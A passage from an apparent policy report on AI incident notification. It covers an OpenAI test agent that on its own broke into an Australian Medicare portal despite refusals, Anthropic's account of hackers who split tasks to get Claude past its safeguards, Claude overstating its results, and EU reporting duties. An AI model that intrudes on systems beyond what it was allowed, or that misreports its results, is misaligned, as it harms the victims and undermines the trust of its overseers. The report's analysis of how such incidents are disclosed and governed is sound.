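On the same day, Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. Gallagher learned of it on 17 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. The documents show that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were not told until about 19 September, nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. By then, government staff were worried that the company would announce the breach before the government was ready to. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 24 September at a press conference in New York.

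### Whose delay it was

| Step | Time taken | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in (19 June) to OpenAI's write-up (by 12 August) | 54 days | OpenAI, which had the logs, and Services Australia, which had the server |
| Write-up to email (10 September) | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email sent to email read (11 September) | 35½ hours | Services Australia, and OpenAI by choosing a different address |
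| Email read to flaw confirmed (15 September) | 4 days, with a weekend in the middle | Services Australia |
| Flaw confirmed to minister informed (17 September) | 2 days | Services Australia |
| Minister informed to prime minister's office informed (about 19 September) | 2 days | The Australian government |
| Prime minister's office informed to public announcement (24 September) | 5 days | The Australian government |

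Just under 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. The press often gives the figure as 84 because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the break-in for the first 54 days. Another 43 days passed between the security team's write-up and Albanese's announcement, of which OpenAI accounts for 29 and the Australian government for 14.

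*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. He was right, but the fortnight his own government took was also long. The last five days are the easiest to defend, because ministers needed to find out what had happened before they spoke, although asking OpenAI before 22 September would have helped.

The email's day and a half in the inbox is harder to explain. If staff check an inbox at the same hour every day, no message waits longer than 24 hours, so either the checks were irregular or somebody missed the email on Thursday. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours. If he is right, even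 a punctual daily check is too slow. The agency had some notice that it needed to improve, because it had already agreed to ten recommendations from the national audit office, ANAO, which had examined how it managed cyber incidents.

OpenAI's 29-day delay was the more serious one. The flaw was still there when the agency's testers confirmed it on 15 September, so for about a month an American company knew a way into an Australian government server that the Australian government did not know about. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it in the meantime. Between rival states, the same silence would do more damage, because officials who learned of it would ask which American agencies had also known.

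Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed with a suggestion from members of parliament that Australia might never have found out without OpenAI's email. The power company in the invented case at least had an alarm, but Services Australia had no sign of trouble, so OpenAI's notice was the only warning it was going to get.

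### Why the email failed as a warning

OpenAI reported the error to a disclosure address, a sensible custom that didn't suit the situation. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's website normally write to the owner's disclosure address, where staff pick out the useful tips. TechRadar grants that the address was a legitimate one for an ordinary person but finds it an odd choice for a company of OpenAI's size reporting its own model's error. The custom assumes that the writer is a bystander, but OpenAI was running the model that intruded and had more to tell than a bystander would.

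Kwon told parliament that the staff involved had seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to reach the agency's technical people, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In retrospect, he said, it would have been more appropriate to report the incident directly to government officials.

Yet OpenAI chose a poor address even for a technical message. Services Australia has a Cyber Security Operations Centre that works around the clock and would have answered a phone call at 2.42 a.m., whereas the email waited until Friday afternoon.

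The wording of OpenAI's notice made things worse. It began with "We are notifying you of a security vulnerability" and recommended that the responsible team investigate. Further down, it said that OpenAI's model had read parts of internal files and created a file on the server, so a careful reader could have worked out that there had been an intrusion. But when McDonald alerted his colleagues four days later, he too described a potential vulnerability, and his team spent its first working days establishing whether the flaw existed. That is the right first step for a tip from a stranger, but when a company admits that its software has already been inside the server, the agency should first find out what the software did. The admission alone is also enough reason to call the Signals Directorate, which Services Australia did only after confirming the flaw.

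OpenAI's security team offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. But the passages of the email quoted by Information Age and TechRadar come from the team as a whole and name nobody to telephone, and the message closes with only "Best". The Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That probably mattered less than the lack of follow-up. Information Age's timeline shows no call or second email from OpenAI on the Friday or the Monday. On either day, asking whether the agency had read the email would have revealed that it was treating the message as a routine tip.

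Senior people at OpenAI and in the Australian government also seem to have been poorly informed. When Altman met Marles, the deputy prime minister, OpenAI's security team had already had its write-up for about three weeks. Altman may have known and kept quiet, but Kwon's admission that internal communication about the breach "could have been much better" makes it more likely that nobody had told him. If Altman had known, he could have told Marles in person a week before the email, and Marles could have found the right agency himself. On the Australian side, the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach about four days after the Signals Directorate did.

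The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, relaying the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for science and technology, said a proper notice should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place. He thought OpenAI's failed on all three counts. But OpenAI waited because it wanted a complete account, and a rule requiring the same message to be both prompt and complete would give the next company the same excuse.

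OpenAI could easily have had a first notice ready in mid-August. It needed time to establish that its agent had taken no patient records, but it could quickly have told the agency which page had the flaw and that an OpenAI model had used it on 19 June. Kwon acknowledged this when he said it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also wanted to go through "all the right channels", so that several parts of a government would hear at once. In this case that would have meant calling the operations centre, so that somebody could fix the flaw, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. It helps to have a contact like the coordinator in advance, as American labs do in London, where they already work with the UK AI Security Institute.

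### Washington and Canberra

Kwon's explanation concerned whom OpenAI should have told in Australia. It does not establish whether the company also told CAISI or any other US agency, or whether Washington and Canberra discussed the break-in. The email predated the White House's October demand for incident reports, so any warning through the US government would have depended on OpenAI volunteering the information while it was still preparing a message for the victim.

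Albanese complained directly to OpenAI, speaking to Altman himself and expressing the country's "extreme concern", Engadget reports. If an American agency had broken into an Australian server, he would presumably have called the White House. Australia could deal with a chief executive because it had little reason to suspect that the US government was behind the agent, a possibility that would have greatly worried officials in Beijing. The Medicare case is therefore good evidence about how fast a direct warning travels and how it can get lost, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a hostile government would believe one.

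Technology-policy experts told Reuters that the breach could push Albanese towards tougher AI laws, which would put more pressure on Australia's alliance with the United States, already tested by Australia's ban on social media for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI also had other business with the government it was warning. Canberra had refused to exempt it and Anthropic from copyright law for training their models, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. There is no sign that this delayed OpenAI's email, but a company that wants something from a foreign government has a reason to put off giving it bad news.

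### OpenAI's account and the government's

OpenAI and the Australian government agree on most of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". The models had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that they accessed patient records.

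Albanese said that the portal had kept returning refusals and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Bot Mutiny quotes his government's November media release as describing a "rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites" and calling the disclosure "inadequate". But Albanese described the direct consequences as minor.

OpenAI and the Australian government differed for a time on how many systems the agents had affected. The first announcement also mentioned the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles said on 24 September that the agents' contact with these three bodies appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. OpenAI contradicted him in an apology on 29 September, which said its agents had used an exposed access key connected with a Victorian health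 reporting system to retrieve configuration details and survey totals. It later added that a model had obtained information from a New South Wales fire-history service about a database that the operators had not meant to publish. By 6 October the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

Marles had little choice but to rely on what OpenAI had found so far, because the company held the records. He could still have said that its review was unfinished. A government that presents a developer's early findings as settled fact will have to correct itself in public if they turn out to be wrong, and to a rival state the correction would look like evidence that it had lied.

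Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's list of incidents. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, identified several attacks by OpenAI's agents that had not been public. Engadget, citing the New York Times, describes attempts in May to break into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and Data USA, a site that presents American government statistics. A Transluce official thought the Medicare case might be the first in which an agent decided on its own to hack a government.

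### What the companies promised

An Australian Senate inquiry asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to attend a hearing on 1 October. According to White, both companies declined to send executives because of the short notice, and the Senate cancelled the hearing. On 6 October a different inquiry, the joint select committee on AI, heard from Kwon in Sydney. Altman had declined to come, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that his absence spared the company some publicity.

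Kwon began by apologising. He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately and update them regularly, monitor new models more closely during training, and step in at once if it found an agent capable of unauthorised actions. The company was also reviewing tests of its agents dating back to November 2025. It had already created an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, as reported in The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites.

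The size of the review suggests that other countries will receive similar messages. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The company had about 50 petabytes of data to review, and was using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. The volume of data partly explains why one Australian agency had to wait. It is also a reason to contact governments first, because a government that misreads an unexplained intrusion can do far more harm than a university library can.

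Anthropic told the same committee that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. According to The Standard, both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify. Their support commits them to little until someone sets a deadline or a penalty. Their acceptance of the principle still matters, because they could have argued that a foreign parliament should not regulate tests run in California.

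OpenAI had also announced a new disclosure framework in September, which Engadget describes as a way to release information faster when the company's systems behave in unintended ways. The announcement covered six further incidents. In the same post, OpenAI doubted that the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Faster publication would help researchers and the public, but it would not have solved the problem at Services Australia, which needed a private call. It could have made things worse, because the portal's flaw was still open when the email arrived, and a public notice in August would have shown attackers where to look. The staff in Canberra who feared an early announcement had reason to worry. A company that plans to publish quickly should tell the victim first, agree on a repair deadline, and publish on that date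 even if the government finds it embarrassing.

### The review and the planned law

On 24 September the government set up a task force for a rapid review. The prime minister's department, PM&C, ran it with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI and Services Australia itself. The full title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describes a review of the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident. Until then, official policy, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* explains, had been to handle major AI incidents under existing procedures, chiefly the general crisis management framework, which is of little use until someone tells the officials who run it about an incident.

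Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. He did not publish the report, and suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Marles said the report showed that Australia's current cybersecurity protections were "really good". Nobody outside the government can check this claim, and it seems at odds with the agency's failure to notice the break-in. The tabled emails, which came out two weeks later only because a senator asked, are still the best public evidence of what the officials did.

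Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", but Recommendation 3, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no starting date.

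Recommendation 4 is the most useful for getting a first message early. It asks the government to consider protecting AI developers and others who report incidents or near misses. The protection would resemble Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack. With such protection, OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to want every fact settled before anyone wrote to Canberra. Covering near misses is also sensible. An agent that probes a government website and fails to get in has caused no harm, but the government would want to know, and the probing might look like preparation for an attack.

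Recommendation 8, by contrast, is that officials consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". If the government adopts both recommendations, it will have to decide whether prosecutors can use a company's early report as evidence of the new offence, which would remove most of the protection.

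OpenAI does not face criminal penalties. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics.

The duties are to be part of an AI bill. In September ministers planned to introduce it by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, but by November the plan was to introduce it in 2027. A new AI safety regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, which the AI Safety Institute would carry out. Companies would also have to publish their safety frameworks and maintain security controls both during development and after release. The Medicare agent was an internal model under evaluation, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

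Such a law would require an American lab to warn Canberra directly, regardless of what it had told Washington. Australia would be following the European Union, which already sets deadlines for foreign developers to report serious incidents. The Australian government has not yet said how long companies would have to report. Albanese expects national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, to specify how companies should send a notice. Those standards will need to name an office that is staffed around the clock and knows whom to alert.

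## Anthropic's public report on a Chinese state hacking campaign

OpenAI's email to Canberra was about something its own agent had done. In September 2025, by contrast, Anthropic found that people were using its model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies, and concluded that they worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic made this public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

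Governments normally decide whether to make an attribution, a claim about who is responsible for an attack, because the accused state may respond with protests or retaliation. Security companies have also made such claims, as in 2013, when the American firm Mandiant blamed a unit of the Chinese army for years of thefts from companies. Mandiant worked mainly from traces left on the victims' machines, whereas Anthropic had the user accounts of the hackers it reported, because they were using its product.

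### From detection to publication

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. It named the group responsible GTG-1002. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the case to Congress on 17 December, in a hearing published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said Anthropic detected the operation within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated it.

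Congressman Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the hackers had hidden their location behind a private network and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. They also claimed to be testing their targets' defences.

During the ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", and worked with the authorities as it gathered usable intelligence. Anthropic does not date these steps, so it is unclear whether victims or officials heard first. The phrase "as appropriate" suggests that some targets may not have been notified. Anthropic does not name the authorities. When Congressman Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for its help, Graham could not say and offered to follow up. Anthropic also passed technical traces of the attack to other AI labs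 with which it has sharing agreements. It published its report about seven weeks after the ten days ended.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. Graham's written testimony mentions foreign governments among the targets, but not how they learned of the attacks. Anthropic may have warned them itself, as Microsoft had warned Ukraine about Russian attacks, or left that to the US government.

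According to Anthropic, the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to using them. Anthropic's web summary of the report gives a figure of perhaps four to six human decisions per campaign. The company based its percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of requests but does not explain what it counted as a unit of work. In what he called a preliminary estimate, Graham said the model had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

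The web summary first claimed that the model had made thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The mistake was a small embarrassment on a company blog, but an error of that size in a government's formal accusation would have given the accused state an easy reply.

### Why this was not a malfunction warning

When a company's own agent escapes, the company knows who caused the incident. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see from its logs in detail what Claude had done on the hackers' instructions, but identifying the hackers was an intelligence judgement, which could be wrong even if every log was accurate.

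Shutting off the model also achieved less than it would have with an escaped agent. Closing the hackers' Claude accounts took away their tool, but they kept the passwords they had stolen. Claude had created hidden user accounts inside victims' systems, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. The victims needed to know quickly which hidden accounts to delete, and for that it hardly mattered who had created them.

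The logs were also not fully reliable, because Claude often overstated its results, listing passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. If Anthropic had warned every organisation that the model recorded as compromised, it would have raised false alarms. Anthropic therefore needed some of the ten days to check the results. It could still have told organisations early that somebody had tried to get in and that it had not yet confirmed whether they succeeded.

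The biggest difference is who should receive the message. If Anthropic was right, the Chinese state already knew that the attack was deliberate, so there was no accident for Beijing to misread. A private warning to Beijing would not have calmed anyone, and it would have shown the hackers' employers how much an American company could see.

### The evidence for blaming China

In November, Anthropic claimed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but published no reasons. Its report also contained no network addresses or similar traces that outside researchers could check. CyberScoop, a trade publication, called the campaign "likely-Chinese", a fair description of what outsiders could know.

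Graham gave the reasons for attributing the campaign to China five weeks later, in written testimony. Anthropic had technical evidence from the hidden network through which the group reached Claude. The targets matched those China was already known to pursue. The operators also worked Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

The network evidence may be strong, but Graham did not describe it. The choice of targets is weak evidence by itself, since many countries' spies would want files from technology companies and foreign governments. Office hours indicate a time zone that China shares with several of its neighbours. Holidays narrow it down, though an impostor could copy them.

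China had no public holiday in September 2025, and its National Day break began on 1 October, after the ten-day investigation. The holiday evidence must therefore come from a longer record of the group's habits than the campaign Anthropic described, perhaps from earlier use of the same accounts, though Graham did not say where it came from. Together, his reasons make it likely that the operators were in China. The claim that the state employed them depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic has kept to itself or shared privately.

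Anthropic may have had good reasons not to publish exactly how it identified the hackers, since that would show them what to change. Graham said Anthropic had given the technical traces to its partners, but sharing them answers only the partners' doubts. A government that received the accusation from a company would need to see the evidence before acting on it, and the accused government would never see it.

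Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion. In the same testimony, Graham argued for keeping American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He reasoned that an American company had been able to catch the hackers because they had needed an American model, and that with better chips, China could build its own models and American labs would no longer see the attacks. This is a serious argument, but the policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Chinese officials and anyone in Washington who wanted to sell the chips would have noticed that.

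### How the claim hardened in Washington

The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 26 November to ask him to testify. The letter repeated the attribution, citing only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article. At the hearing, Magaziner stated as fact that the Chinese government had attacked the United States, and asked why President Trump was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified, spoke of targets across the United States, although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. Graham, testifying for Anthropic, called the hackers a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, whereas the November report had called them state-sponsored.

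The committee's letter and Graham's testimony added no evidence for the attribution, and neither mentions an American agency that agreed with it. Anthropic had worked with the authorities, but they may not have reached the same conclusion. Only the president and his officials can accuse a foreign state on behalf of the United States, so members of Congress could not do so.

As with a direct warning, Beijing has to guess whether the company speaks for Washington. In quiet times, Washington may find this ambiguity convenient because it can benefit from the accusation without having to defend it. In a crisis the ambiguity would be dangerous. If a lab announced that China was behind an attack on a power grid, the president would face demands to respond before his own agencies had examined the evidence. The timing of a report matters too. Anthropic published its report two weeks after Trump and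 Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, and did not say in it whether any official knew the date in advance.

Anthropic has since published such reports routinely. The German malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 numbered groups under the company's September 2026 report on misuse, though they may not all work for states.

### The distillation accusations

In 2026 American labs made a different complaint about China, and this time the US government publicly backed them. The complaint was about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually a better one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but the American labs forbid outsiders to do it with theirs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had been banning suspicious accounts since early 2025.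 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in early 2026.

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to Congress that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI cut off users linked to Alibaba and that month reported the suspicious activity to the US government, according to Večernji list's *Veliki propust SAD-a*, a Croatian account of a Financial Times report.

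OpenAI was in a better position to identify these users than Anthropic had been with GTG-1002. OpenAI and Google had been legally selling access to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, even though the Pentagon lists the parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. A company generally knows who its corporate customers are, but OpenAI had also chosen to sell to these ones, which made it awkward to complain about what they did next.

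On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than government sponsorship.

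This accusation went through the companies' home government. They told Washington what they had seen, and Washington decided to make the accusation. OpenAI's report was probably one source among several, since the advisory covers models from four American companies. The advisory came about three months after OpenAI's complaint. That would be far too slow for an accident, but a dispute about copying can wait while officials check the facts.

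The agencies did not check everything in the advisory they signed. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September. The advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies may still be right about the copying, but their document was no more careful than Anthropic's.

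The distillation claims drew an official response from Beijing. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an NPR report, says that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. The ministry's better argument was that the practice is common. The advisory calls distillation a legitimate technique, and Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. The American complaint is then mostly about broken terms of use and evaded controls, which are hard to present as an attack.

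The dispute soon extended to the labs. Days after the advisory, Amodei published an essay warning of the danger of a Chinese lead in AI, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman responded by condemning "fearmongering". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology when he warned of threats to China's critical infrastructure. If an Anthropic engineer had to tell Beijing about an escaped agent, the officials taking the call would already have heard their security minister describe the company's models as a threat.

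The companies still spoke publicly after going through Washington. On 30 September, five days after the White House announced the incident channel with China, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### What an incident line could have carried

The IAPS proposal would keep attribution off the US–China incident channel. If the channel had existed in September 2025, Washington could have used it to report GTG-1002 without attributing it. It could have told Beijing that unknown people had used an American model to attack about 30 organisations in several countries and that the developer had closed their accounts, and it could have listed the addresses and methods to look for.

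That message would have been useful to almost any government. But if Anthropic was right that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, China's intelligence services would have learned from it which of their methods the Americans had discovered. If the hackers were instead criminals or foreigners posing as Chinese, Beijing would have received a valuable warning and might have been able to find them. The rule keeps blame out of the text, but American officials would still have had to decide in private who was responsible before deciding whether to send it.

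Keeping clear state attacks off the hotline, as IAPS suggests, would not have helped, because on the day Anthropic's system flagged the activity, it was not yet clear that a state was behind it. Under a strict duty to notify within hours, the message would have gone to Beijing before anyone had a reason to hold it back. For deliberate misuse by unidentified people, it would be safer to warn the victims' governments first and the rival state only once officials have some idea who is responsible.

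Bessent's idea that each country should warn about its own models makes the problem worse. Claude is an American model, so under a literal reading, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about hackers that Washington believed Beijing had sent. The agreement would need an exception for such cases, and using it would amount to accusing the other country.

Officials can judge how serious an incident is without knowing who did it. None of the eight escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested depends on who was responsible, and an AI-assisted espionage campaign still passed the threshold for immediate international escalation. The criteria determine whether other countries should be told about an incident, but not which countries.

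A notice without attribution would have worked well for a friendly government among the 30 targets, because its technicians could have searched for the hidden accounts the same day and learned of China's role later. Yet the Americans seem to have had no established way to send one. When Congressman Andy Ogles raised sharing information with allies at the hearing, Graham spoke of sharing it among companies and with the US government, where he wanted stronger channels.

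Without the names of the six companies, a crisis message about the distillation dispute would have contained little more than the fact that somebody had asked American models a great many questions. No system had failed and no foreign network needed repair, so the dispute belongs in trade talks.

Some of its side effects might belong there, however. The agencies advise American labs that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers, so that the copied material is less useful. If a Chinese company trained a model on altered answers and the model later failed in a hospital, Chinese engineers would want to know about the alteration. To tell them, the US government would have to admit that an American company had done it deliberately, on official advice.

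Bessent says that Moonshot's model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, which may be another side effect. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a large amount of data from Claude. If Moonshot was passing its users' questions to Claude and keeping the answers, that would explain how the data reached Anthropic. Washington could tell Beijing, without blaming anyone, that an American company was holding Chinese data it had not asked for. But Beijing would ask how the data got there, and Washington could not answer without repeating the accusation against Moonshot.

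## The European Union's duty on foreign companies to report incidents

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union has legally required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, wherever they have their headquarters. They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. An American or Chinese lab that sells its models in Europe may therefore have to tell a foreign authority about an accident, whether or not it has told its own government. By contrast, no Australian law required OpenAI to tell the Australian government about the Medicare break-in.

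### How the law reaches a lab in California

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers that supply models in the EU, wherever the models were built. The legal term for a developer is "provider", which under the European Commission's *Article 3* includes anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, for payment or free of charge. A lab outside the EU must also appoint a person or firm inside it as its authorised representative, with a written mandate to carry out the lab's obligations.

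Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for wide-reaching dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that when a duty has no stated deadline, there is no point at which anyone can breach it.

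The deadlines are in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories can use the Code as evidence of compliance, while other companies must show compliance by other means.

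OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment to report incidents. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and no Chinese lab was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Meta and any Chinese lab with a large enough model on the European market would still have to report serious incidents, but without a fixed deadline.

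### What counts as serious

In the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the deadline for the first report according to the type of harm.

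| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

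Companies have less time to report a hack than a death, probably because a hack may still be going on, whereas it can take weeks to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death. They need not wait for proof that the model caused the harm if they think it reasonably likely.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response, and what it recommends the authorities do. If the company does not know something yet, it records the gap. It adds the root cause later, through updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Australian minister demanded a notice that was both prompt and complete, which is difficult to provide. Staged reports avoid this difficulty because the company can report early and add details later. Zhang and colleagues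 also note the Code's principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives lawyers less reason to hold back a report.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the Code's list. A cybersecurity breach is not among the Act's four outcomes, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A lab whose agent broke into a European server, read some files and left could argue that no serious incident had happened, so the five-day reporting period never began. The law firm Latham & Watkins had this kind of uncertainty in mind when it listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the Code's unanswered questions in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*.

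In their stress test of escalation criteria, Gomez and colleagues found that the EU and Californian rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. All four outcomes in the EU rules require harm to have happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. They think a report should come before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no one can see both the cause and the effect.

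If the power company in the hypothetical case were in Germany, the agent's forty-minute intrusion would not meet the test for reporting within two days because it did not cut off the power. Even a blackout might not meet the test, since engineers can usually restore power and a company could call the disruption reversible. If the lab accepted that the login was a serious breach, it would probably have to report it within five days. But German officials could mistake the intrusion for a hostile act within hours.

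Reporting triggers that apply before harm occurs are also hard to write. When Gomez and colleagues applied their own framework to ten incidents, they marked five for international escalation, gave two a lower-level alert, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. An agent that pursued its own strategy against its developer's wishes received only an alert.

The law is also unclear about unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code's commitment covers a model's "entire lifecycle", and its glossary counts versions with few or no safeguards as the same model. The rules would therefore seem to cover an internal copy of a commercial model with its safeguards removed, but they might not cover a new model that escaped during its first tests.

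### What the Commission can do

In the duty's first year, the Commission could not penalise a company that failed to report an incident. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 hackers that year, in September 2025, shortly after signing the Code. The campaign included successful break-ins, so a first report would have been due after five days, halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. It isn't clear whether the AI Office was among the authorities Anthropic worked with.

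Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Schwab and colleagues looked at eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and only the European AI Office could act on its findings. The Office has also hired outside experts, including METR, an American organisation that tests advanced models, to help assess the risk of losing control of such models.

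The Commission still has to learn that an incident has happened. Firms that build products on another company's model are one possible source. If they think the developer has broken its obligations, including the duty to report, they can complain through the service described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. Such a firm might notice that the model had misbehaved in its own product, but it would have no way of knowing that an agent had escaped from the developer's test environment.

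Signatories to the Code must look for incidents beyond their own logs by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users a way to report problems. This would be most useful for open-weight models. For example, a Chinese lab that followed the Code would have to watch for news reports of a hospital attack involving its model, even if it had no records of the attack.

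### Reports to state governments

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers of frontier models to report incidents to the state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
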